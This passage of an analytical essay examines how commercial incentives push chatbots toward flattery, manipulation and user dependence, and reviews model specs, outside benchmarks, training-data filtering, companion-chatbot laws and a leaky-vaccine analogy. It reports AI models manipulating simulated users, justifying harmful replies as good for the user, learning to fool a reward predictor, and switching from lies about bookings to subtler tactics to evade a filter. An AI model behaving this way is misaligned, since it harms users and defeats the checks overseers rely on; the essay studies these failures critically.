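A company could wait for real outcomes instead, but then it has to work out what caused them. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) studies this problem in simulated businesses, where a customer who receives too little stock may cut its orders weeks later. The problem is harder for a chatbot's developer, because a student's exam result may follow hundreds of conversations with the chatbot, a year of lessons and a bad night's sleep.

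Chance differences between people also hide small effects. Suppose a company compares two groups of students and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If one version of a tutor improves exam results by a fifth of a standard deviation, the company needs about 400 students in each group. If a single reply improves them by a hundredth of a standard deviation, it needs about 157,000. Companies can therefore use delayed outcomes to tell which of two versions serves people better with far fewer users than they would need to tell which replies to reward.

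Even then, the company may have retired both versions before it gets the answer. The exam losses among Chinese students took about two years to appear in full, and models rarely stay in use that long. The result would still be useful if the company trained its current model the same way.

### Optimising for well-being

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that every provider should offer at least one mode that it trains and tests for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in and choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. If the chatbot disagreed with a user, it would briefly explain why, citing evidence or the user's own goals, and the user could always overrule it.

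One of their examples is a person who keeps asking whether someone is still romantically interested in them. Each reply that the other person is probably just busy may be reasonable, but weeks of such replies can put off an honest look at the relationship. No rating of a single reply would penalise this, so Anderson and colleagues suggest three other signals, from cheapest to most expensive:

- **Features of a reply that psychologists link to well-being**, such as inviting the user to consider another person's view. Researchers would first have to check that these features predict real benefits.
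- **A model that predicts how the conversation will turn out for the user.** Training could reward each reply by the amount it raises the prediction.
- **Comparisons of whole conversations**, which favour those that people later regret less. These come closest to the aim but take time to collect.

If a chatbot is rewarded for changes in a prediction of how well things will turn out for a user, it gains nothing by worsening the user's prospects and then restoring them. A drop from 50 to 40 earns −10, and the return to 50 earns +10. But the chatbot could still learn to fool the predictor, and somebody has to decide what counts as turning out well.

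Critics may object that this would let providers decide what is good for their users. Anderson and colleagues reply that people would choose the mode, know what it optimises for and be free to leave it, though they concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. They also point out that companies already shape users' lives by optimising for engagement, with less scrutiny. That is fair, since treating a thumbs-up as success is also a decision about what matters. A provider could reduce its role further by letting users set the goal. For example, a user who wants to see friends more often could ask the provider to judge the chatbot by whether that happens.

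With an opt-in design, the woman who was glad to hear she was right about her sister has no reason to switch to a coach, and the default mode would still face the same pressure to flatter her. Follow-up surveys would also ask people for intimate information.

Well-being can become a misleading target too. A chatbot trained on people's reports of how satisfied they are with their lives could learn to persuade them that everything is fine. Improving people's lives through advice may also be difficult in itself. Anderson and colleagues cite a study in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but were no better off for it.

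### Written rules on engagement and dependence

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. In the Price equation, this mainly changes the transmission term.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a rule called "No other objectives", which bars models from pursuing revenue or upgrades for OpenAI. In one example, a free user who is short of money wants quick coding hints and help with emails, and the model should compare the free and paid plans and mention that the free one may be enough. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages replies that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot, even if they see it as a companion. Neither users nor businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override these rules.

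Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it does them good and not out of compulsion. They accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the kind of help she would endorse is different if she has said she wants to improve. Claude can also give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to.

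This standard suits both a student and a busy professional better than a flat ban on reliance would, and it leaves the final judgement to the user. But it is harder to check, because the model has to guess what someone would endorse, and a model trained to please people may make a self-serving guess. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model nearly always justified its harmful replies as good for the user.

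Rules for a model's replies also do not determine how a company chooses between versions of the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes "No other objectives" as a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". To keep that commitment, a company has to know which time benefits users, and it can't learn that from visits and minutes alone.

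OpenAI tested how well six of its models follow the rules in its Model Spec, using 596 short prompts that covered 225 parts of the document (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Some of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules that OpenAI wrote after training them. GPT-5 Thinking also graded all the answers, including its own, which may have helped it come first.

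Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. Their test uses fewer than three short prompts for each part of the rules, so it reveals little about dependence that develops over weeks. A rule can also fail badly in practice. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against their developers' published rules, gives the example of the update that made GPT-4o flattering.

Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025 and found 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. This figure relates more directly to dependence because OpenAI's internal tests include one for replies that might reinforce unhealthy attachment. It comes from the company's own tests and clinicians' reviews, and it measures replies, not whether any users became less dependent.

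### What an outside test can measure

Researchers outside the large AI companies have less reason to choose a test that makes the models look good. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, such as choosing a product, planning a career or seeking comfort. Each model received a hidden instruction that gave it an objective, then talked to a simulated user for four turns. An AI judge gave each of 15 kinds of manipulation, including false urgency and emotional blackmail, a score from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150.

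Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30, well above the other nine. These four are among the more capable models in the test. GPT-5.4 is too, but it scored lower, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more manipulative.

Flattering feedback was among the most common tactics, while outright denial of facts never appeared in 13,000 conversations. Yue and colleagues suspect that ordinary safety training penalises blatant tactics but not subtle ones. Users who punish only the harms they can see would let subtle tactics persist in much the same way.

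The researchers also scored how well the simulated user kept an independent judgement, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each extra point of fabrication or false authority was associated with a drop of more than 0.1, about three times the drop for flattering feedback. This is weak evidence about people, because GPT-4o both played the user and judged the conversations. GPT-4o is also known for flattery, so it may misjudge how much harm flattery does.

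The hidden instructions also limit the scores, which show how a model behaves when somebody gives it a goal, not how often it manipulates people in ordinary use. DeepSeek-V3.2's behaviour changed a great deal with both harmful and harmless instructions, so a company that builds an app on such a model can make its behaviour much better or worse by rewriting the system prompt. A buyer would need a test of the finished app as well as the model.

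Published scores change the pressure on a company only if someone acts on them. An employer comparing several suppliers might use them, but someone downloading a companion app is more likely to look at its star rating, which comes from people who may enjoy the flattery. Scores that did reach ordinary users could have a large effect. In the earlier example of a franker chatbot, a trustworthy score that raised users' accuracy from 60% to 75% would cut the extra revenue needed to make frankness profitable from 50% to 20%.

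Developers have adopted some of these measures themselves. Anthropic, for example, uses sycophancy as one measure of how well Claude gives personal guidance. It is hard to tell whether outside scores influenced this, since public scandals over flattering chatbots also gave companies a reason to do it.

### When the test becomes the target

A model trained to do well on a test may improve its score without treating users any better. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could happen with common measures of flattery, which count signs such as validation and a positive tone. The researchers had a model rewrite Reddit comments that told someone they were in the wrong, so that the comments engaged more with that person's point of view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored as more sycophantic.

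In another experiment, 200 people compared original replies with rewritten ones that kept the same verdict. They rated the rewritten human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the recipient would be more likely to listen to them. Rewriting AI replies raised their ratings by only 0.13 points. A company that trained its chatbot to score well on these measures could therefore make it colder without making its advice more honest.

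Isley and colleagues found that it worked better to have the model reach its own judgement before working on the wording. This made replies more receptive without making them more deferential. The model might then tell the woman who quarrelled with her sister that her anger was understandable and that she should still apologise. Such replies could also make honesty less costly for a company, because fewer users would leave a frank chatbot they liked.

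Making a test count for more does not solve the problem, because a heavy enough penalty can favour models that only look helpful, as with Lo and Zhao's penalties. Williams and colleagues' filter likewise led a model to replace lies about bookings with a subtler tactic. Evaluators can make a test harder to game by keeping some scenarios secret, replacing them often and following real users, but a company that keeps revising its model until it passes will still select for whatever the test misses.

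### Filtering out persona text

Developers also choose what data their models train on. Some people who posted manifestos for Spiral Personas hoped that future models would train on them. This would let a pattern spread regardless of what happened to the person who posted it. A developer that removes these texts from its training data blocks that spread and takes away the reward for posting them.

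Filtering training data leaves the other routes open. A user can still paste a seed into a chatbot, keep a persona in the chatbot's memory, post the persona's messages on a forum, or move it to a model whose developer doesn't filter. A model can follow a seed even if it saw no such text in training. It can also assemble a similar persona from the science fiction and mystical writing that remain in its data.

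A filter also selects for texts that evade it. If it screens for spirals and talk of recursion, manifestos without them will get through, and authors can copy the ones that do. Screening for what helps a text spread, such as requests to repost it or messages addressed to future models, might work better, because a manifesto that dropped those requests to escape the filter would probably spread less among people. But news reports and research quote the same passages, so the filter could remove them too, and a model trained without them may be worse at recognising such a persona when a user introduces one.

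It is also unclear how much the training data matters. When Lopez's seeds worked on GPT-5, the model may have learned from earlier manifestos or just followed the prompt. A developer could find out by training two small models, one with the manifestos and one without, and giving both the same seeds.

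## Changing market rules and legal duties

A developer that trains flattery out of its chatbot may lose users to a rival that leaves it in. External rules can reduce that disadvantage because they bind the rival too. They can make it easier for users to leave a product, tie a company's income to how its users fare, or penalise particular conduct.

### Easier exit

Leaving a chatbot has become easier in some ways. ChatGPT users can download their chat history, and since October 2025 Anthropic has let people export what Claude remembers about them and import memories from other chatbots. Links to other software are also becoming portable, because the Model Context Protocol, an open standard, lets different companies' AI systems use the same connection to a calendar or database.

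Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can obtain the personal data they gave a company in a form that other software can read. Regulators interpret this right as excluding whatever the company inferred. A user can therefore get her messages but perhaps not the chatbot's notes about her, which may be what she would miss most if she switched to another chatbot.

US federal law requires online sellers to offer a simple way to stop recurring charges. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, also tried to require that cancelling be as easy as signing up, but an appeals court struck down its rule in 2025 over a procedural mistake. Since June 2026, online sellers in the EU have had to provide a button for withdrawing from a contract during the cooling-off period, which usually lasts 14 days. Users can notice gushing praise in that time, but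 the loss of a skill takes longer to notice.

In the subscription example, making cancellation easier could either reduce or increase exploitation. If it doubled k, the strength with which exploitation drives users away, the most profitable degree of exploitation would fall from 0.17 to 0.05. But easier cancellation also leads people who had forgotten they were paying to leave. That raises c0, the share of users who leave regardless of exploitation, which makes more exploitation profitable.

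Being able to leave also protects only users who know they have a reason to. Suppose 10% of exploited users notice the harm in a given month, and lock-in keeps half of them from leaving. Removing the lock-in raises the monthly loss of exploited users from 5% to 10%, which would certainly matter to the company. If only 1% notice, the loss rises only from 0.5% to 1%. And if people enjoy flattery, easier switching helps a flattering chatbot take users from a more candid one.

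Portable memory may even carry some of the flattery over to a new chatbot. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, all 14 models agreed inappropriately more often when they had a profile of the user. Someone who switches chatbots to escape flattery might do better to transfer only some of her saved memories.

### Tying income to benefit

The simplest reform of this kind would keep advertising separate from answers, so that a sponsor can't buy a recommendation. OpenAI already promises this. A law could make the promise binding and require companies to keep ads and information about what advertisers pay out of the model's input, since models recommend a drug more often when their input includes an ad for it. The strongest objection is that companies also earn more from advertising when people visit more often. A company could keep sponsors out of every answer and still release whichever version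 of its chatbot brought people back most often. To prevent that, the separation would also have to cover decisions about training and release.

Payment by outcome goes further, because a company that doesn't help earns nothing. Intercom, for example, has charged businesses 99 cents for each customer service query its AI agent resolves. But a query can count as resolved when the customer leaves without asking for more help, and some of those customers have presumably given up.

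The main difficulty with paying for outcomes is that someone has to define the outcome and work out who caused it. In an invented example, AI tutors earn $50 for each student who passes an exam. One tutor takes 100 strong students, of whom 80 would have passed anyway, and gets 84 through, earning $4,200. Another takes 100 weak students and raises the number who pass from 30 to 50. It earns only $2,500, although it helped five times as many people. A company paid this way would look for students who don't need its tutor. Paying for improvement over a comparison group would fix this, but it requires the kind of trial that Bastani and colleagues ran, and some kinds of help, such as advice about a quarrel, have no agreed measure of success.

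Doctors and lawyers have a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put their patients' and clients' interests ahead of their own. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed similar duties for companies that hold people's personal data, which he calls information fiduciaries. Under such a duty, chatbot users would not have to detect harm as it happened, because a court could examine the company's records years later and see whether it had kept a feature that it knew was bad for them.

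Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company that makes its money from its users' attention cannot be loyal to both those users and its shareholders. A duty of loyalty to users would then either mean little or force the company into a different business. For some companion apps, forcing that change might be the aim. A more practical worry is that courts are good at spotting conflicts of interest but much less good at judging advice. A court could easily decide that a chatbot should not have pushed an upgrade on someone who was short of money, but it would struggle to decide whether the chatbot should have told a woman to apologise to her sister.

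A legal duty that depends on what a company knew gives the company a reason not to investigate. Such a duty would work better if testing were compulsory, and California has taken a step toward that. According to the Associated Press's *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026), laws signed in September require chatbot operators to assess risks before release. Separate laws, which Anthropic supported, provide for a register of AI auditors who must be financially independent of the companies they audit.

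### Laws on companion chatbots

Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, and to have a protocol for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help.

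*New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) requires an AI companion to have a crisis protocol and to show a notice that it is not human at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation. A companion could meet these requirements and still flatter its users and plead with them to stay.

An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes an earlier version of SB 243, the state's chatbot law, that would have required companies to undergo regular audits and take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from giving users unpredictable rewards or encouraging them to use the chatbot more. The final law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), omits these requirements. It requires a crisis protocol and, for users whom the company knows to be minors, a reminder every three hours to take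 a break. CalMatters (2025) reports that two advocacy groups, Tech Oversight and Common Sense Media, moved their support to a stricter bill, AB 1064. The governor vetoed that bill, which would have barred chatbots for children unless companies showed that the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of harming a child.

Oregon and Washington passed laws in March 2026 that address engagement. Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires reasonable measures against rewards meant to maximise a minor's time with a companion, and against messages that try to arouse guilt or sympathy when a minor wants to leave. Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the House version of that state's law, lists eight manipulative techniques, including excessive praise designed to foster attachment, isolating minors from family and friends, and asking them to buy things to keep the relationship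 going.

| Law | Conduct it reaches | Conduct it misses | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Lack of a crisis protocol or of notices that the companion is an AI | Flattery, guilt and dependence | Attorney general |
| California SB 243 | Much the same, plus sexual content and missing break reminders for known minors | Flattery, guilt and dependence | Injured users |
| Oregon | Also rewards, guilt and false claims aimed at minors | The same engagement tactics aimed at adults | Injured users |
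| Washington | Also praise, romance, isolation and sales pressure aimed at minors | The same tactics aimed at adults | Injured users and attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Manipulation of anyone that causes significant harm | Small harms spread over many people | Public authorities |

These lists don't fit the evidence on farewells well. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, pleading and demands made people want to leave the app, while a hint that the companion had one more thing to say kept them longest without annoying them. Oregon's rule clearly covers pleading, but the hint works through curiosity rather than guilt or sympathy, so the rule covers it only if a court treats the promised remark as a reward. Whether Washington's ban on discouraging breaks covers the hint is almost as uncertain. The laws are therefore clearest about tactics that companies might have dropped anyway because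 they drive users away.

Some companion chatbot laws may also fail to cover general assistants such as ChatGPT, although many people ask them for personal advice. New York and Oregon define a companion partly by whether it asks unprompted questions about emotions, and New York excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for research, technical help or efficiency. California and Washington base their definitions on what a chatbot can do, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes as a broader approach. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to write state rules in ways that exempt some of their key products.

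A duty that applies only when a company knows that a user is a minor gives the company a reason not to ask users their age. Oregon's duties also apply when a company has reason to believe that a user is a minor, and Colorado and Georgia require companies to make some effort to estimate users' ages.

In California and Oregon, an injured user can recover $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if they are higher. In the subscription example, exploitation earned the company an extra $41 per user. If each successful claim involved one violation, about one exploited user in 24 would have to win $1,000 to wipe out that gain. A user might prove several violations, which would make the law more effective, but she would first have to realise she had been harmed and then prove it in court. Washington's law works through the state's consumer protection act, under which users can sue for their actual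 losses (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Those losses are hard to calculate when the harm is less time spent with friends.

Tobey and colleagues report that Connecticut's law, by contrast, forbids a company from offering a companion chatbot to minors if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. A company therefore can't avoid the ban by switching to a new tactic that causes the same harm. But a user who pushes hard enough can draw a language model into almost any kind of interaction, so the safest response for companies may be to exclude minors altogether, including those who would have benefited.

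California's September laws also limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). A firm limit changes a company's incentive more directly than a reminder does, because the company gains nothing from trying to keep a child talking past the limit.

### Broader rules and lawsuits

The EU protects adults too. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that distort people's decisions and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An AI companion that talked a lonely pensioner out of her savings would be an obvious target, but one that made a million people slightly less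 willing to apologise probably would not, because no single user would suffer significant harm. A company might also argue that nobody purposely designed a habit its model picked up from users' ratings.

The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with addictive design and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, and had planned to propose it in late 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on the text of any proposal, so the rules are unlikely to take effect soon.

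In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they earn money from engagement with their companion chatbots and how they check for harm to children. These orders only collect information, but the FTC also has a general power over unfair practices, which are those that cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. That power suits this problem rather well because people can hardly avoid a harm they can't see.

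Private lawsuits mostly concern the worst outcomes. A wrongful death suit filed in 2024 alleged that Character.AI's chatbots drew a child into an exploitative relationship, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death. The company and Google, which the family had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026. Such a suit can cost a company a great deal, but it requires an identifiable victim and a severe injury, and it comes only after the harm is done.

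By October 2026 the company behind Character.AI was in bankruptcy. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a filing in which 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale. The company had voluntarily restricted what minors could do on its platform, and the states feared that a buyer could lift those restrictions. They were also concerned about the private conversations the company holds, many about users' mental health and relationships. A penalty can threaten a firm's survival without removing its product, because the characters, data and methods may pass to a new owner.

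In 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to California and 28 other states, which had accused it of deliberately designing features to addict children. This is the largest sanction so far for designing products to hold attention. It is large enough for a chatbot company to take seriously, but it came about three years after the states sued in 2023, whereas OpenAI can change ChatGPT's manner every month.

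### Vaccines that let a disease spread

Every AI companion law on the list requires a crisis protocol, and several require little else except a notice. Such a rule may save lives without changing the company's reasons for fostering dependence. Biologists have studied similar partial protection in vaccines.

A vaccine is called leaky, or imperfect, if vaccinated people or animals can still catch and pass on the disease. Some leaky vaccines mainly prevent symptoms. In the square-root example of the virulence trade-off, infections that didn't kill the host would end at 10% a day, and the most successful strain killed its hosts at 10% a day. If every host gets a vaccine that cuts the death rate from any strain by three-quarters but doesn't affect transmission, a strain that used to kill at 40% a day kills at only 10%. It also spreads twice as fast as the strain that used to be most successful,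 so it takes over. Infected hosts who are vaccinated then die as fast as infected hosts did before the vaccine, while those who are unvaccinated die four times as fast.

Gandon, Mackinnon and Nee (2001) worked out this theory in *Imperfect vaccines and the evolution of pathogen virulence*. In one of their simulations, the virulence that selection favoured nearly tripled, from 0.0153 to 0.0418, when 90% of hosts were vaccinated. The result depends on what the vaccine does. In a related model in *Imperfect vaccination*, Gandon, Mackinnon and colleagues found that vaccines that make infection less likely select against virulence.

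The best-known test uses Marek's disease, a viral infection of chickens that causes paralysis and tumours. It seldom killed until the 1950s, but some of today's strains kill every unvaccinated bird. Since 1970 farmers have used vaccines that keep birds alive but let them catch the virus and shed it in dust from their feathers.

In *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens* (2015), Read, Baigent and colleagues infected chickens with five strains of a virus. The mildest killed 60% of unvaccinated birds over two months, and the two deadliest killed all of them within ten days, before the birds had shed much virus. Most vaccinated birds infected with the deadliest strains survived. They shed virus more slowly than unvaccinated birds with the same strain, but kept shedding for weeks, so they shed several orders of magnitude more in total.

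They then housed infected birds with ten unvaccinated companions. The two deadliest strains killed all the unvaccinated infected birds within ten days, and no companion caught the virus. Vaccinated birds infected with the same strains lived for 30 days or more, and all their companions caught the virus and died. A slightly milder strain, which took six days longer to kill all the unvaccinated birds, spread to companions whether or not the infected birds had been vaccinated.

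These experiments show that vaccination can keep such strains in circulation, but not that it created them. Read and colleagues point out that farming also changed in other ways. Broiler chickens, for example, now live half as long as they once did, which by itself should favour harsher strains.

Human vaccines have mostly not had this effect. *Which 'imperfect vaccines' encourage the evolution of higher virulence?* (Bull and Antia, 2022) finds no major increase in virulence after almost a century of vaccination, with whooping cough as a possible minor exception. One reason is that many human vaccines stop transmission. Another is that a virus can adapt to a vaccine without becoming more dangerous. It can grow faster to offset the vaccine's effect, which makes it more dangerous to unvaccinated people, but it can also change so that immunity from the vaccine no longer works against it. Gandon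 and colleagues' model left out the second response.

### Do crisis prompts work like leaky vaccines?

Suppose, with invented figures, that a companion app could earn an extra $2 million a year by making its users more attached. Without safeguards, this change would cause one extra death every two years, and each death would cost the company $10 million in court. The expected cost of $5 million a year would exceed the gain, so the company would not make the change. If a crisis prompt prevented four-fifths of those deaths, the expected cost would fall to $1 million a year and the change would be profitable. The company would then make it, causing one extra death every ten years instead of none, and many other users would lose free time and friends.

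The crisis prompt has the same effect here as the Marek's disease vaccine in chickens, because it removes the harm that was restraining the company and leaves the gain. Break reminders and notices that the companion is an AI could have a similar effect if they made a company look responsible without reducing its users' dependence. Crisis prompts are still worth having, but relying on them alone is dangerous.

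The comparison with a virus depends on what was already restraining the company. A virus that kills its host loses its means of spreading, but losing one subscriber barely affects a company. Most of the restraint on companies comes from courts and newspapers, so lawmakers can preserve it. California's law does this to some extent, because complying with it does not relieve a company of its duties under other laws, and a family can still sue a company that showed every required prompt.

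Bull and Antia's distinction suggests that companies may change tactics more often than they escalate. If a law bans companions from making users feel guilty at the end of a conversation, the easiest response is to have the companion drop a hint instead, rather than make it more harmful in some other way. The change would not help users, though it might not leave them worse off.

Protecting only some users can put the others at greater risk. Cressler and colleagues describe models in which vaccinating part of a population concentrates infections in the rest, so the parasite adapts mainly to unvaccinated hosts. Most of the rules on engagement protect minors. A company that can no longer profit from manipulating minors has more reason to refine its methods on adults, including 19-year-olds who were protected two years earlier.

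Regulators can also act on the gain from exploiting users instead of the symptoms, which is closer to a vaccine that blocks infection. Session limits do this, as would a rule that made companies give up any revenue from a banned tactic. Cressler and colleagues also mention vaccines that neutralise a parasite's toxin. The parasite still uses resources to make the toxin but gains nothing from it, so milder strains may take over. A phone that held back a companion app's notifications until the user chose to look at them would have a similar effect.

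To tell whether crisis prompts are having the chicken vaccine's effect, regulators would need to know how strongly companies pursue attachment before and after introducing the prompts. From July 2027, California will collect each company's yearly count of crisis referrals. A rising count could mean that the company is detecting distress better, that it has more users, or that its companion is making more of them miserable. Figures on hours of use and on how heavy users fare over a year would help distinguish between these explanations, but SB 243 doesn't require companies to report them.
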